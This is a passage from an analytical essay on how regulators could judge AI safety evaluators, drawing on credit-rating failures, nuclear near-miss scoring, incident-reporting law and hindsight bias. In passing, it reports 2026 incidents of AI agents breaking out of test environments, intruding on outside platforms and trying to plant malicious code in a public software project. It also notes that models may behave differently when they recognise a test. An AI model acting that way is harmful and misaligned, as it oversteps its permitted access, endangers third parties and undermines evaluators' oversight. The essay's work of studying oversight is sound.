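These theorems are less damaging in practice than they sound. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) points out that they prove a winning strategy exists without showing Bob how to find it. Bob also has to know the test, or at least the odds with which Alice will choose among several. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass every test of this kind, so a regulator might catch him by keeping her criteria secret, though that would be awkward for a public body.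 A more basic problem is that METR's six assurances contain no probabilities, so a regulator can't apply even the averaging test to them.

### How a tester can catch him

The impossibility result depends heavily on requiring the test to pass a true expert under every possible process. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, illustrates this with one forecast of rain. A forecaster who gives rain a chance of at least 50% passes if it rains, and one who gives it less passes if it stays dry. An impostor who guesses at random passes half the time. A real expert does no better if the true chance of rain is exactly 50%, so the test is worthless in the worst case. But if the tester thinks every chance of rain from 0 to 100% is equally likely, a real expert passes three-quarters of the time on average. If the tester initially gave even odds that the forecaster was an impostor, a failed test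 should raise that probability to two-thirds.

A tester with prior beliefs can therefore do much better, and *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test for her. She makes her own forecasts and updates them as results arrive. The expert passes if his forecasts eventually give the observed results a higher probability than hers do and don't become nearly identical to hers too quickly. Without the second condition, an impostor could guess boldly until he was ahead and then copy her. Under the tester's own prior, an impostor has no chance of passing. A true expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the right probabilities on her own, and she then has little need for his forecasts.

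Suppose a regulator thinks 2% of systems are dangerous but can't tell which, so she forecasts 2% each time. If C forecasts 0% each time, the first visible failure will be an event C called impossible, and C can never recover. If C forecasts 2%, it fails the test because it has only copied her. But Stewart's test is conclusive only in the long run. After 20 systems without a failure, C's forecasts of 0% have assigned the results 1.5 times the probability that the regulator's forecasts did, so C is ahead. The test also needs a suitable prior. If the tester thinks the results come from one of two known processes, each equally likely, an impostor can pick one and pass about half the time.

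Another approach restricts the kinds of theory an expert may hold. Sandroni and Shmaya consider "exchangeable" processes, in which the order of results doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. With this restriction and unlimited data, they construct a test that an impostor can't be sure of passing. Unlimited data isn't enough without the restriction, and no finite amount of data is enough even with it. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, restrict theories differently and require the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. Exchangeability is a poor fit for AI systems, because the order of results probably matters when systems keep becoming more capable.

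Alice doesn't need to restrict theories if she has a second expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test requires no prior knowledge of the process, but one of the two experts must be informed. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each expert's forecasts remain calibrated given what the others predicted. A true expert is guaranteed to pass this test no matter what the other experts do.

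Comparing two evaluators works fastest when they disagree about particular systems. Suppose each forecasts the same 100 systems, two of which fail. The unskilled evaluator gives every system a 2% risk, while the skilled one gives five systems 20% and the rest about 1%. If one of the five fails and one of the rest fails, the results are about six times as probable under the skilled evaluator's forecasts. If both failures are among the five, the results are roughly 140 times as probable. The 20 clean clearances were only 1.2 times as probable from A as from B. Two evaluators seldom publish forecasts about the same AI system, though, and both may be unskilled.

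Alice can even expose a lone expert who lacks skill, without needing a prior, if Bob hands over a complete theory before any results arrive. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test. The theory has to include Bob's forecast for every possible sequence of events, so Alice can reject him partly for predictions about situations that haven't occurred. An AI evaluator might have to state how its verdict would change if the developer removed a safeguard or the model became much more capable. But if Bob claims to forecast only a limited distance ahead, the impossibility result applies again. METR's Frontier Risk Report covers one month, and most evaluators sensibly avoid claims about the distant future. This caution makes them more credible in one way, but it also rules out this kind of test.

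Even an evaluator that passes a good test may be relying on other people's skill. Silva's main result is that a fake expert can sometimes keep a reputation forever by using information from clients. His inspiration was the oracle at Delphi, whose priests could learn a great deal from influential visitors who came from many lands. The clients in Silva's model get good advice, so nobody can tell from the record of results that the expert has no special insight.

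An AI evaluator without skill could build a good record by repeating what developers' own safety teams told it. It would look reliable while those teams were right and honest, but it would fail when they were wrong or dishonest, which is when an independent check matters most. METR's May 2026 review of automated research is some evidence that METR does more than this, since METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on its own tests.

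### When a reputation is worth protecting

A skilled evaluator may also have reasons to ignore what it finds. If A wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems, most of its warnings are false, and its verdicts are correct for 949 systems out of 1,000, while C's are correct for 980. An evaluator that wanted only to give as many correct verdicts as possible would therefore ignore its own test and clear every system. *Credit Rating Industry*, Jeon and Lovo's 2013 survey of research on the agencies that grade bonds, describes a model by Mariano with the same result. In the model, when default is very unlikely, an agency that cares about looking accurate and isn't sure of its own evidence ignores that evidence and gives the rating everyone expects.

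The agencies also face a financial temptation, because bond issuers have paid them for ratings since the early 1970s. The agencies argued that they would never be lax, because their business depended on their reputations. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested this argument with a mathematical model. Investors in the model don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or will give whatever rating pays best. Honest ratings improve an agency's reputation, which lets it charge more for a high rating, but it earns nothing from a low rating because the project doesn't go ahead.

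An opportunistic rating agency therefore rates honestly for a while and then inflates ratings for profit. Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If such ratings are a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. In this model, a long good record can be a reason for more suspicion. Mathis and colleagues propose replacing payment by issuers with a "platform-pays" system.

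By this reasoning, METR should be less tempted to soften its findings than a firm that depends on AI developers for income, because it says it takes no money from them. But METR depends on developers for access, so it has some reason to be agreeable if it wants to be invited back. The model applies more directly to Irregular, which sells evaluations to developers, although there is no public evidence that Irregular has softened its findings for them.

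Other economists have more faith in reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) present a model in which concern for reputation leads agencies to rate soundly even though issuers pay them. They blame bad ratings more on regulators' reliance on ratings than on issuers paying for them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, argue that the value of a reputation changes with fees, the probability of default and other economic conditions. An agency's past honesty may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a boom.

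Honest evaluators' assurances can also mislead if developers choose which ones to publish. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows how this selection inflates bond ratings, especially for complex products on which agencies disagree. An evaluator with B's detection rate clears a dangerous system half the time. If a developer asks three such evaluators whose errors are independent, at least one will clear the system 88% of the time, and the developer can publish only that result.

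### The AAA mortgage securities

Credit ratings became a costly test of reputation. Before 2007, banks pooled many mortgages and divided the claims on each pool into layers called tranches. The lowest tranches absorbed losses first, so agencies could give the top ones their highest grade, AAA. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60% of these structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

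The rating agencies could point to an excellent record. In April 2007, Standard & Poor's (S&P, 2007) told the US Senate that investment-grade structured securities had defaulted at an average rate of 0.04% a year since 1978. The rate for the riskier "speculative" grades was 2.33%. Investment grade includes several grades below AAA, so the AAA record was presumably at least as good.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted how many structured tranches of all grades Moody's, another large agency, downgraded each year.

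| Year | Tranches rated in January | Downgraded that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15,298 | 46 | 0.3% |
| 2003 | 38,147 | 1,947 | 5.1% |
| 2006 | 71,462 | 885 | 1.2% |
| 2007 | 94,127 | 6,801 | 7.2% |
| 2008, to 22 September | 111,988 | 29,545 | 26% |

Nearly a third of the 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had carried AAA ratings. A regulator who judged Moody's at the end of 2006 would have seen tens of thousands of ratings and few recent downgrades. But banks had issued 47,055 tranches in 2006 alone, five times as many as in 2000, and many of the ratings had therefore had little time to prove wrong.

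The ratings also shared a weakness. Jeon and Lovo report that in 2007 Fitch, the third large agency, used a model that assumed house prices would keep rising and that would break down if prices fell by 2%. Thousands of apparently separate successes therefore depended on the same condition. Benmelech and Dlugosz likewise blame statistical models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting together. They also find some signs of ratings shopping, since tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping can explain only part of the collapse.

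A downgrade is a change of opinion, and final losses on some AAA securities were surprisingly small. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig of losses up to December 2013. AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers, had lost 0.42% of their principal on average, compared with 2.2% for those backed by prime mortgages. Ospina and Uhlig accept that even 0.42% is a lot for an AAA security. The worst damage came from products that repackaged such securities into new pools. These products accounted for 42% of the $520 billion that financial institutions had written off in Benmelech and Dlugosz's figures. Whether the AAA ratings were false assurances therefore depends on which securities one counts, and on whether one judges them by downgrades, market losses or unpaid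 principal.

The agencies defended themselves. In September 2007, S&P (2007) told the Senate that "our reputation and our track record are the core of our business". It said that some of its data had proved less reliable than in the past, and that the housing market had collapsed faster and further than it had anticipated. Moody's chief executive later testified that his agency had published warnings about mortgage risks since July 2003 and adjusted its assumptions. Senate investigators replied in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that both agencies had kept issuing inflated ratings for years despite their own warnings, then abruptly reversed course in July 2007.

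The defence has some force, because an honest agency with a bad model could have produced the same ratings as a cynical one. Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime securities rated AAA had risen over eight years, even after allowing for other factors. Their model predicts this rise, but growing overconfidence might also have caused it. But the warnings weaken the defence, because they show that the agencies had recognised the danger while still issuing ratings that implied it was small.

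The credit rating agencies kept their power after losing their reputations. Jeon and Lovo attribute this partly to regulations that required investors to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed ratings whether or not anyone trusted them. New competitors do not reliably improve ratings. Ratings became less informative when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, but when S&P entered the market for rating insurers, it applied stricter standards than the incumbent.

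California's registry of AI evaluators could create similar captive demand if developers come to need a listed evaluator's approval. In 2010, the US Congress tried to undo the rating agencies' privilege by ordering federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, but private contracts and investment guidelines continued to use the ratings.

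## What can near misses and small incidents add?

An unskilled evaluator can keep a good record for years because the failures that would expose it are rare. Near misses happen more often and usually come sooner, so a regulator who counted them would have more evidence.

Suppose a dangerous system that an evaluator wrongly cleared has a 10% chance of causing a visible serious failure within a year, and an 80% chance of causing a visible near miss. To tell evaluators A and B apart by serious failures alone, a regulator would need about 14,700 clearances from each. If she counted near misses instead, she would need about 1,800. But if 1% of harmless systems also produced something that looked like a near miss, she would need about 5,700, because most of the events she counted would come from harmless systems.

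Near misses are useful only if someone knows how often they become serious and that rate stays roughly constant. For example, a developer might improve the filters that stop small incidents without fixing the flaws that could cause a catastrophe. Near misses would then become rarer while the danger stayed the same.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators regained control. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor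 core.

NRC staff first screen plants' mandatory event reports. They then enter the failures that happened into a computer model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For an event such as a loss of outside electricity, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. For a hidden fault, such as a backup generator that would not have started, the score is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the basic threshold for a precursor at one in a million, though it is higher for some events at some plants. A score of one in 10,000 makes a precursor "important", and one in 1,000 makes it "significant".

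In 2024 nuclear plants filed 165 reports, and the NRC screened out 141 of them. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists the ten precursors identified after closer analysis, nine from reports and one from an inspection. The most dramatic events were not always the most dangerous. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant took the fire brigade 41 minutes to put out, but the NRC calculated a six-in-a-million chance of core damage, below that plant's threshold for a precursor. At Catawba, a faulty ventilation controller in one generator room did count as a precursor because the fault had lasted 274 days.

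The scores also don't depend on blame. After a generator failure affected two reactors at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC could not attribute the failure to any deficiency by the operator. It still scored the event, at one in 100,000 for one reactor and half that for the other. Scoring AI incidents without first assigning blame would be useful, because people can argue for months about whether the model, the test or the evaluator was at fault.

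Scoring matters because a simple count of precursors can badly misrepresent the risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside electricity, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Each carried roughly 67 times as much risk as the average of the others. Without those two, the count would have been almost the same, but the total risk would have been only about a third as large.

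The pattern is similar over a longer period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* that the NRC assessed 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. Of these, 262 exceeded one in a million, and three exceeded one in ten.

Small numbers limit even this programme. In the three years to 2024, the NRC found 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators, matching the highest count for any three-year period, but no statistically significant trend. Hunter takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that oversight is working. That may be right, but 74 events in ten years may be too few to reveal a moderate change in either direction. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main aim was to measure risk across all plants, not to judge individual ones. An AI regulator would want to judge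 individual evaluators, which is harder.

### Scoring an AI agent's failed attack

In the UK AISI's July 2026 incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project but failed because a maintainer refused it. The run was a serious incident and also a near miss for something worse. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

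An analyst could adapt the NRC's method to score such an event by taking the agent's attempt as given and multiplying the probabilities that each remaining defence would have failed. All the figures below are invented.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer approves the code | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| No later check catches it | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| The uncaught code causes serious harm | 1% | 10% | 50% |
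| **Probability of serious harm** | **0.01%** | **1.5%** | **36%** |

The pessimistic score is 3,600 times the optimistic one, and most of the numbers in either column are defensible. The score depends heavily on the maintainer's vigilance. If the chance of approval rises from 5% to 80% while the other two figures stay at their middle values, the score rises from 0.25% to 4%.

The defences may also fail together. Code good enough to deceive a maintainer might also deceive the next reviewer. If that raised the second figure in the middle column from 50% to 90%, the score would rise to 2.7%. AISI reports that a member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. This second defence also depended on one person being careful.

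Suppose an evaluator had assured the public that this model would not attack outside software. A regulator who wanted to count the near miss as a fraction of a failure in the evaluator's record would have to choose a value anywhere from one ten-thousandth to more than a third. The NRC can narrow such a range for reactors because their parts are known and engineers have long records of how often those parts fail. Nobody has comparable records of how open-source maintainers respond to AI agents with invented identities.

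### Why a fixed ratio doesn't work

Industrial safety managers long used a simpler method. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers drew the ratio as a triangle and often concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top. If AI incidents followed such a ratio, a regulator could estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting near misses and dividing by the number of near misses per catastrophe.

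Heinrich's ratio covered 330 accidents, all of the same kind and all happening to the same person, a qualification that many later users dropped. Fred Manuele, a safety specialist who reviewed Heinrich's work decades later, could not find the original records. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found ten minor injuries for every serious one, instead of Heinrich's 29.

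The rates of small and large accidents can even move in opposite directions. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that deaths in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991 tended to be more common when other accidents were less common. BP's refinery at Texas City had a good record on ordinary injuries before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. Measures that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent explosions, and an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refinery processes were safe.

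For AI, small events should count only if they share a cause with the serious failure in question. A drop in complaints about false or offensive chatbot answers would be almost no evidence about the risk of sabotage. An agent that breaks into an outside system to finish a task is more informative, because a catastrophe could begin the same way. But a regulator would still have to estimate how often such break-ins lead to something worse.

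### Learning from reports that nobody can count

Near misses can also reveal how a failure might happen, even when nobody can say how probable it is. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

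Partly in response, the space agency NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA's role matters because pilots might not confess their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

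NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a rate. If 25 pilots report the same type of error, it happened at least 25 times, but nobody knows how many other pilots made the same error without reporting it. Suppose one airport has 100 such errors a year and pilots report half of them, while another has 400 and pilots report 5%. The first airport will have 50 reports and the second 20, so the more dangerous one will look safer. The count can also jump because of publicity, or because pilots think a controller has noticed their mistake and want the protection that reporting gives them.

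A similar system for AI could have spread useful warnings. OpenAI's teams saw agents break out of test environments two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. A confidential report on how the agents did it might have led other developers and evaluators to check their own environments, without showing whether OpenAI's tests were worse than theirs.

### Feeling safer after a narrow escape

People who hear about a near miss may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on which version the participant read, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, but rated the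 manager whose mission failed significantly differently.

In their second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one of these experiments, two groups received the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to take the risk, because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

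Becoming more confident after a good outcome can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks a manoeuvre has either a 10% or a 50% chance of destroying a vehicle, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 30%. After one safe attempt it should fall to about 24%, because a safe result is more likely if the true risk is 10%. If she already knows that the risk is exactly 30%, one safe attempt shouldn't change her estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating could explain their results. They concluded that people came to feel less danger without necessarily lowering the probability they would state.

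How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger when they interpreted near misses as disasters that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw them as disasters that almost happened. AISI's account supports both interpretations because it reports no evidence of real-world harm but describes the margin as narrow. A reader who remembers only that no harm was found may underestimate the danger.

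Other evidence is mixed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no sign that this false alarm made residents ignore warnings about the second, Fran. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a paper on Irish agricultural students, cites some studies in which near misses made farmers more cautious and others in which they made farmers less cautious. A regulator therefore can't assume that publishing near misses will make people more careful.

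Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen (2011), in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, report that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied, and that managers ignored or misread most of them. This is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show that they predict disasters well, because the study started from disasters and looked backwards. Measuring how often near misses lead to disaster would also require counting the ones that led to nothing.

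### Getting more from one event

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, a 1991 article by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, discusses how organisations can learn from very few cases. One method is to study a single event in much greater detail, using several observers with different interests. An accident or a narrow escape contains many smaller decisions, and each is evidence even though there was only one final outcome. Another method is to treat what happened as one of many possibilities and work out the others, which March and colleagues called "near-histories".

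Near misses can be ambiguous evidence. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them. Organisations may settle on a shared interpretation that is wrong.

AI evaluators have an advantage over airlines because they can restart a model from the middle of an incident and see what else it might have done. Anthropic's reruns of its internal research model, for example, suggested that the model had stopped its attack by luck. If it had stopped in 95 of 100 reruns, the incident would have been decent evidence of restraint.

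Reruns can replace some of the guesses in a precursor score with measurements. For example, an evaluator could measure how often an agent tries to deceive a maintainer, but not how often it would succeed with a real one. The model may also recognise a rerun as a simulation and behave differently, so the measured rate can be wrong.

### METR's catalogue and the public databases

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 includes a catalogue of misalignment incidents, which are relevant to the motive of the companies' internal agents. For its overall assessment, METR used its own tests, information from the companies, their published model reports, other public literature, and an exercise in which a METR staff member worked inside Anthropic to probe its defences.

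The catalogue is better evidence of what kinds of misbehaviour occur than of how often it occurs. METR says that companies redacted some interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company might have few incidents in the catalogue because its agents behave well, its monitoring is weak, or its lawyers are cautious about disclosure.

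In March 2026, METR inferred from the minor misbehaviour Anthropic had missed that it might have missed more. This reasoning resembled precursor analysis, but without the scores. To quantify that possibility, METR would have needed to know how many interactions Anthropic had examined and how often missed minor misbehaviour accompanies missed serious misbehaviour.

Public databases have wider coverage but less detail. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and uses AI to summarise and classify them. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm was only possible. A single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers the break-ins during Irregular's tests. It dates them to between April and July 2026 and gives the number of affected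 organisations as three, so it omits the January break-in. It also attributes the events to misconfigured test environments, which was Anthropic's initial diagnosis before the company revised it.

The number of entries in such a database reflects press coverage as much as AI behaviour, because an attack that a maintainer quietly blocks seldom becomes news. The entries are still useful for finding cases, if the reader then checks the organisations' own reports for the number of runs, which safeguard stopped the event and who noticed it.

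### Why the evaluator that reports more may be better

In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. But the better-led units had higher recorded error rates. Her explanation was that nurses in those units felt freer to admit and discuss mistakes, so more errors came to light.

AI evaluators could differ in the same way. Suppose evaluator A has ten incidents in its own tests in a year, finds eight and publishes them all. Evaluator B has 30, finds three and publishes those. A registry that ranked evaluators higher for publishing fewer incidents would put B first, although B had three times as many incidents and overlooked 90% of them. That ranking would also give A a reason to search less carefully.

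An evaluator may report more incidents because it has more of them or because it detects and discloses more of them. The details of the reports help to distinguish these explanations. An evaluator that discovers its own incidents, rather than hearing of them from victims or journalists, probably has decent monitoring. If it publishes small incidents as well as large ones, it probably isn't waiting to disclose them until it can no longer hide them. Readers also need the number of runs to calculate an incident rate.

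AISI does well by these criteria. It found the incident itself, published the number of runs, and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. This doesn't excuse the unsafe test, but an evaluator that ran the same test and never checked its network traffic would have a cleaner record only because it missed the same incident.

### What the law requires

Most AI reporting laws don't cover near misses. In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds. Three require actual harm:

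- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if it results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.

The fourth category is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", so the legislature deliberately left out many near misses.

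| | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Mostly not, except for some deception of the developer |
| **New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027** | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Largely follows California |
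| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident |

California has a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers have 24 hours to report it to an authority that can respond, such as the police, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

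The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category seems to fit the break-ins of summer 2026 best, though it is debatable whether the duty covers a model that its developer is still testing.

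State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Its proposal covers conduct that "could" bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information, which would probably include some failed attempts.

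On 18 November 2026 the California governor's office recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout a model's development. These recommendations are not yet law. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms. Developers and evaluators have described far fewer separate cases in detail, so the governor's office may be counting runs, or cases the public has not heard about. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make.

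None of these reporting duties applies to evaluators as such. Irregular would not have to report a break-in during one of its tests, although the developer might have to if the harm were serious enough. AISI disclosed its incident voluntarily. SB 53 also requires a channel for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, and an evaluator could use it.

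Some information about smaller incidents may still reach the state. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the data anonymised and combined. Like the NRC's programme, this report may help people judge the industry's overall risk, but it won't help them choose between evaluators.

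Developers and evaluators also have less protection than pilots when they report voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion although no California reporting rule required it to. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may be justified, since the FAA's protection for pilots doesn't cover accidents either. But a company that later discovers a smaller incident it has no duty to report has a reason to keep quiet, because it would get no protection for reporting it.

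## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of an evaluator?

More reporting would give regulators more incidents by which to judge evaluators, but anyone who reviews an incident already knows how it ended. That knowledge can distort the review in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision differently depending on its result, even when the information available at the time was the same.

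Suppose an evaluator clears a system after estimating a 2% chance that it will break into an outside network, and the system then does. A reviewer who now thinks any competent team would have said 20% may be showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 2% estimate but still marks down the evaluator's reasoning because of the break-in is showing outcome bias.

### The founding experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first direct test of hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. One group read only the account, while four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so he misled three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. On average, students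 rated an outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely if they were told it had happened. Those told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among those told no outcome.

The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone who rereads an evaluator's file after a failure may likewise see a minor caveat as a clear warning.

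In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess what students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The third task is the closest to reviewing an evaluator, because the reviewer has to work out what somebody else could have foreseen.

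Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an effect size of 0.60. Effect sizes are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other was on the same subject and reported its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe one experiment. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but these results are a reason not to assume that it is always large.

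In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants the probabilities of the outcomes to isolate outcome bias. Twenty students rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

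Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that knowing the outcome distorts judgement. A partner twice chose a deck of cards on a student's behalf, and both won money if the card drawn was red. In one version the partner tried a deck of unknown composition, lost, switched to a deck that was half red, and lost again. Switching made sense, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones. In the other version the partner won with the unknown deck, switched anyway, and won again. Switching made less sense after a win. Yet the students trusted the lucky partner more, although the unlucky one had chosen better. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

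*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect of the outcome on their evaluations of the decision was 1.10 when the doctor made it and 0.77 when the patient did. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the effect was still 0.64 among the 44 who thought it shouldn't.

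### Doctors, jurors and judges

Knowing the outcome also distorts professionals' judgement. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in the severity of the injury. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

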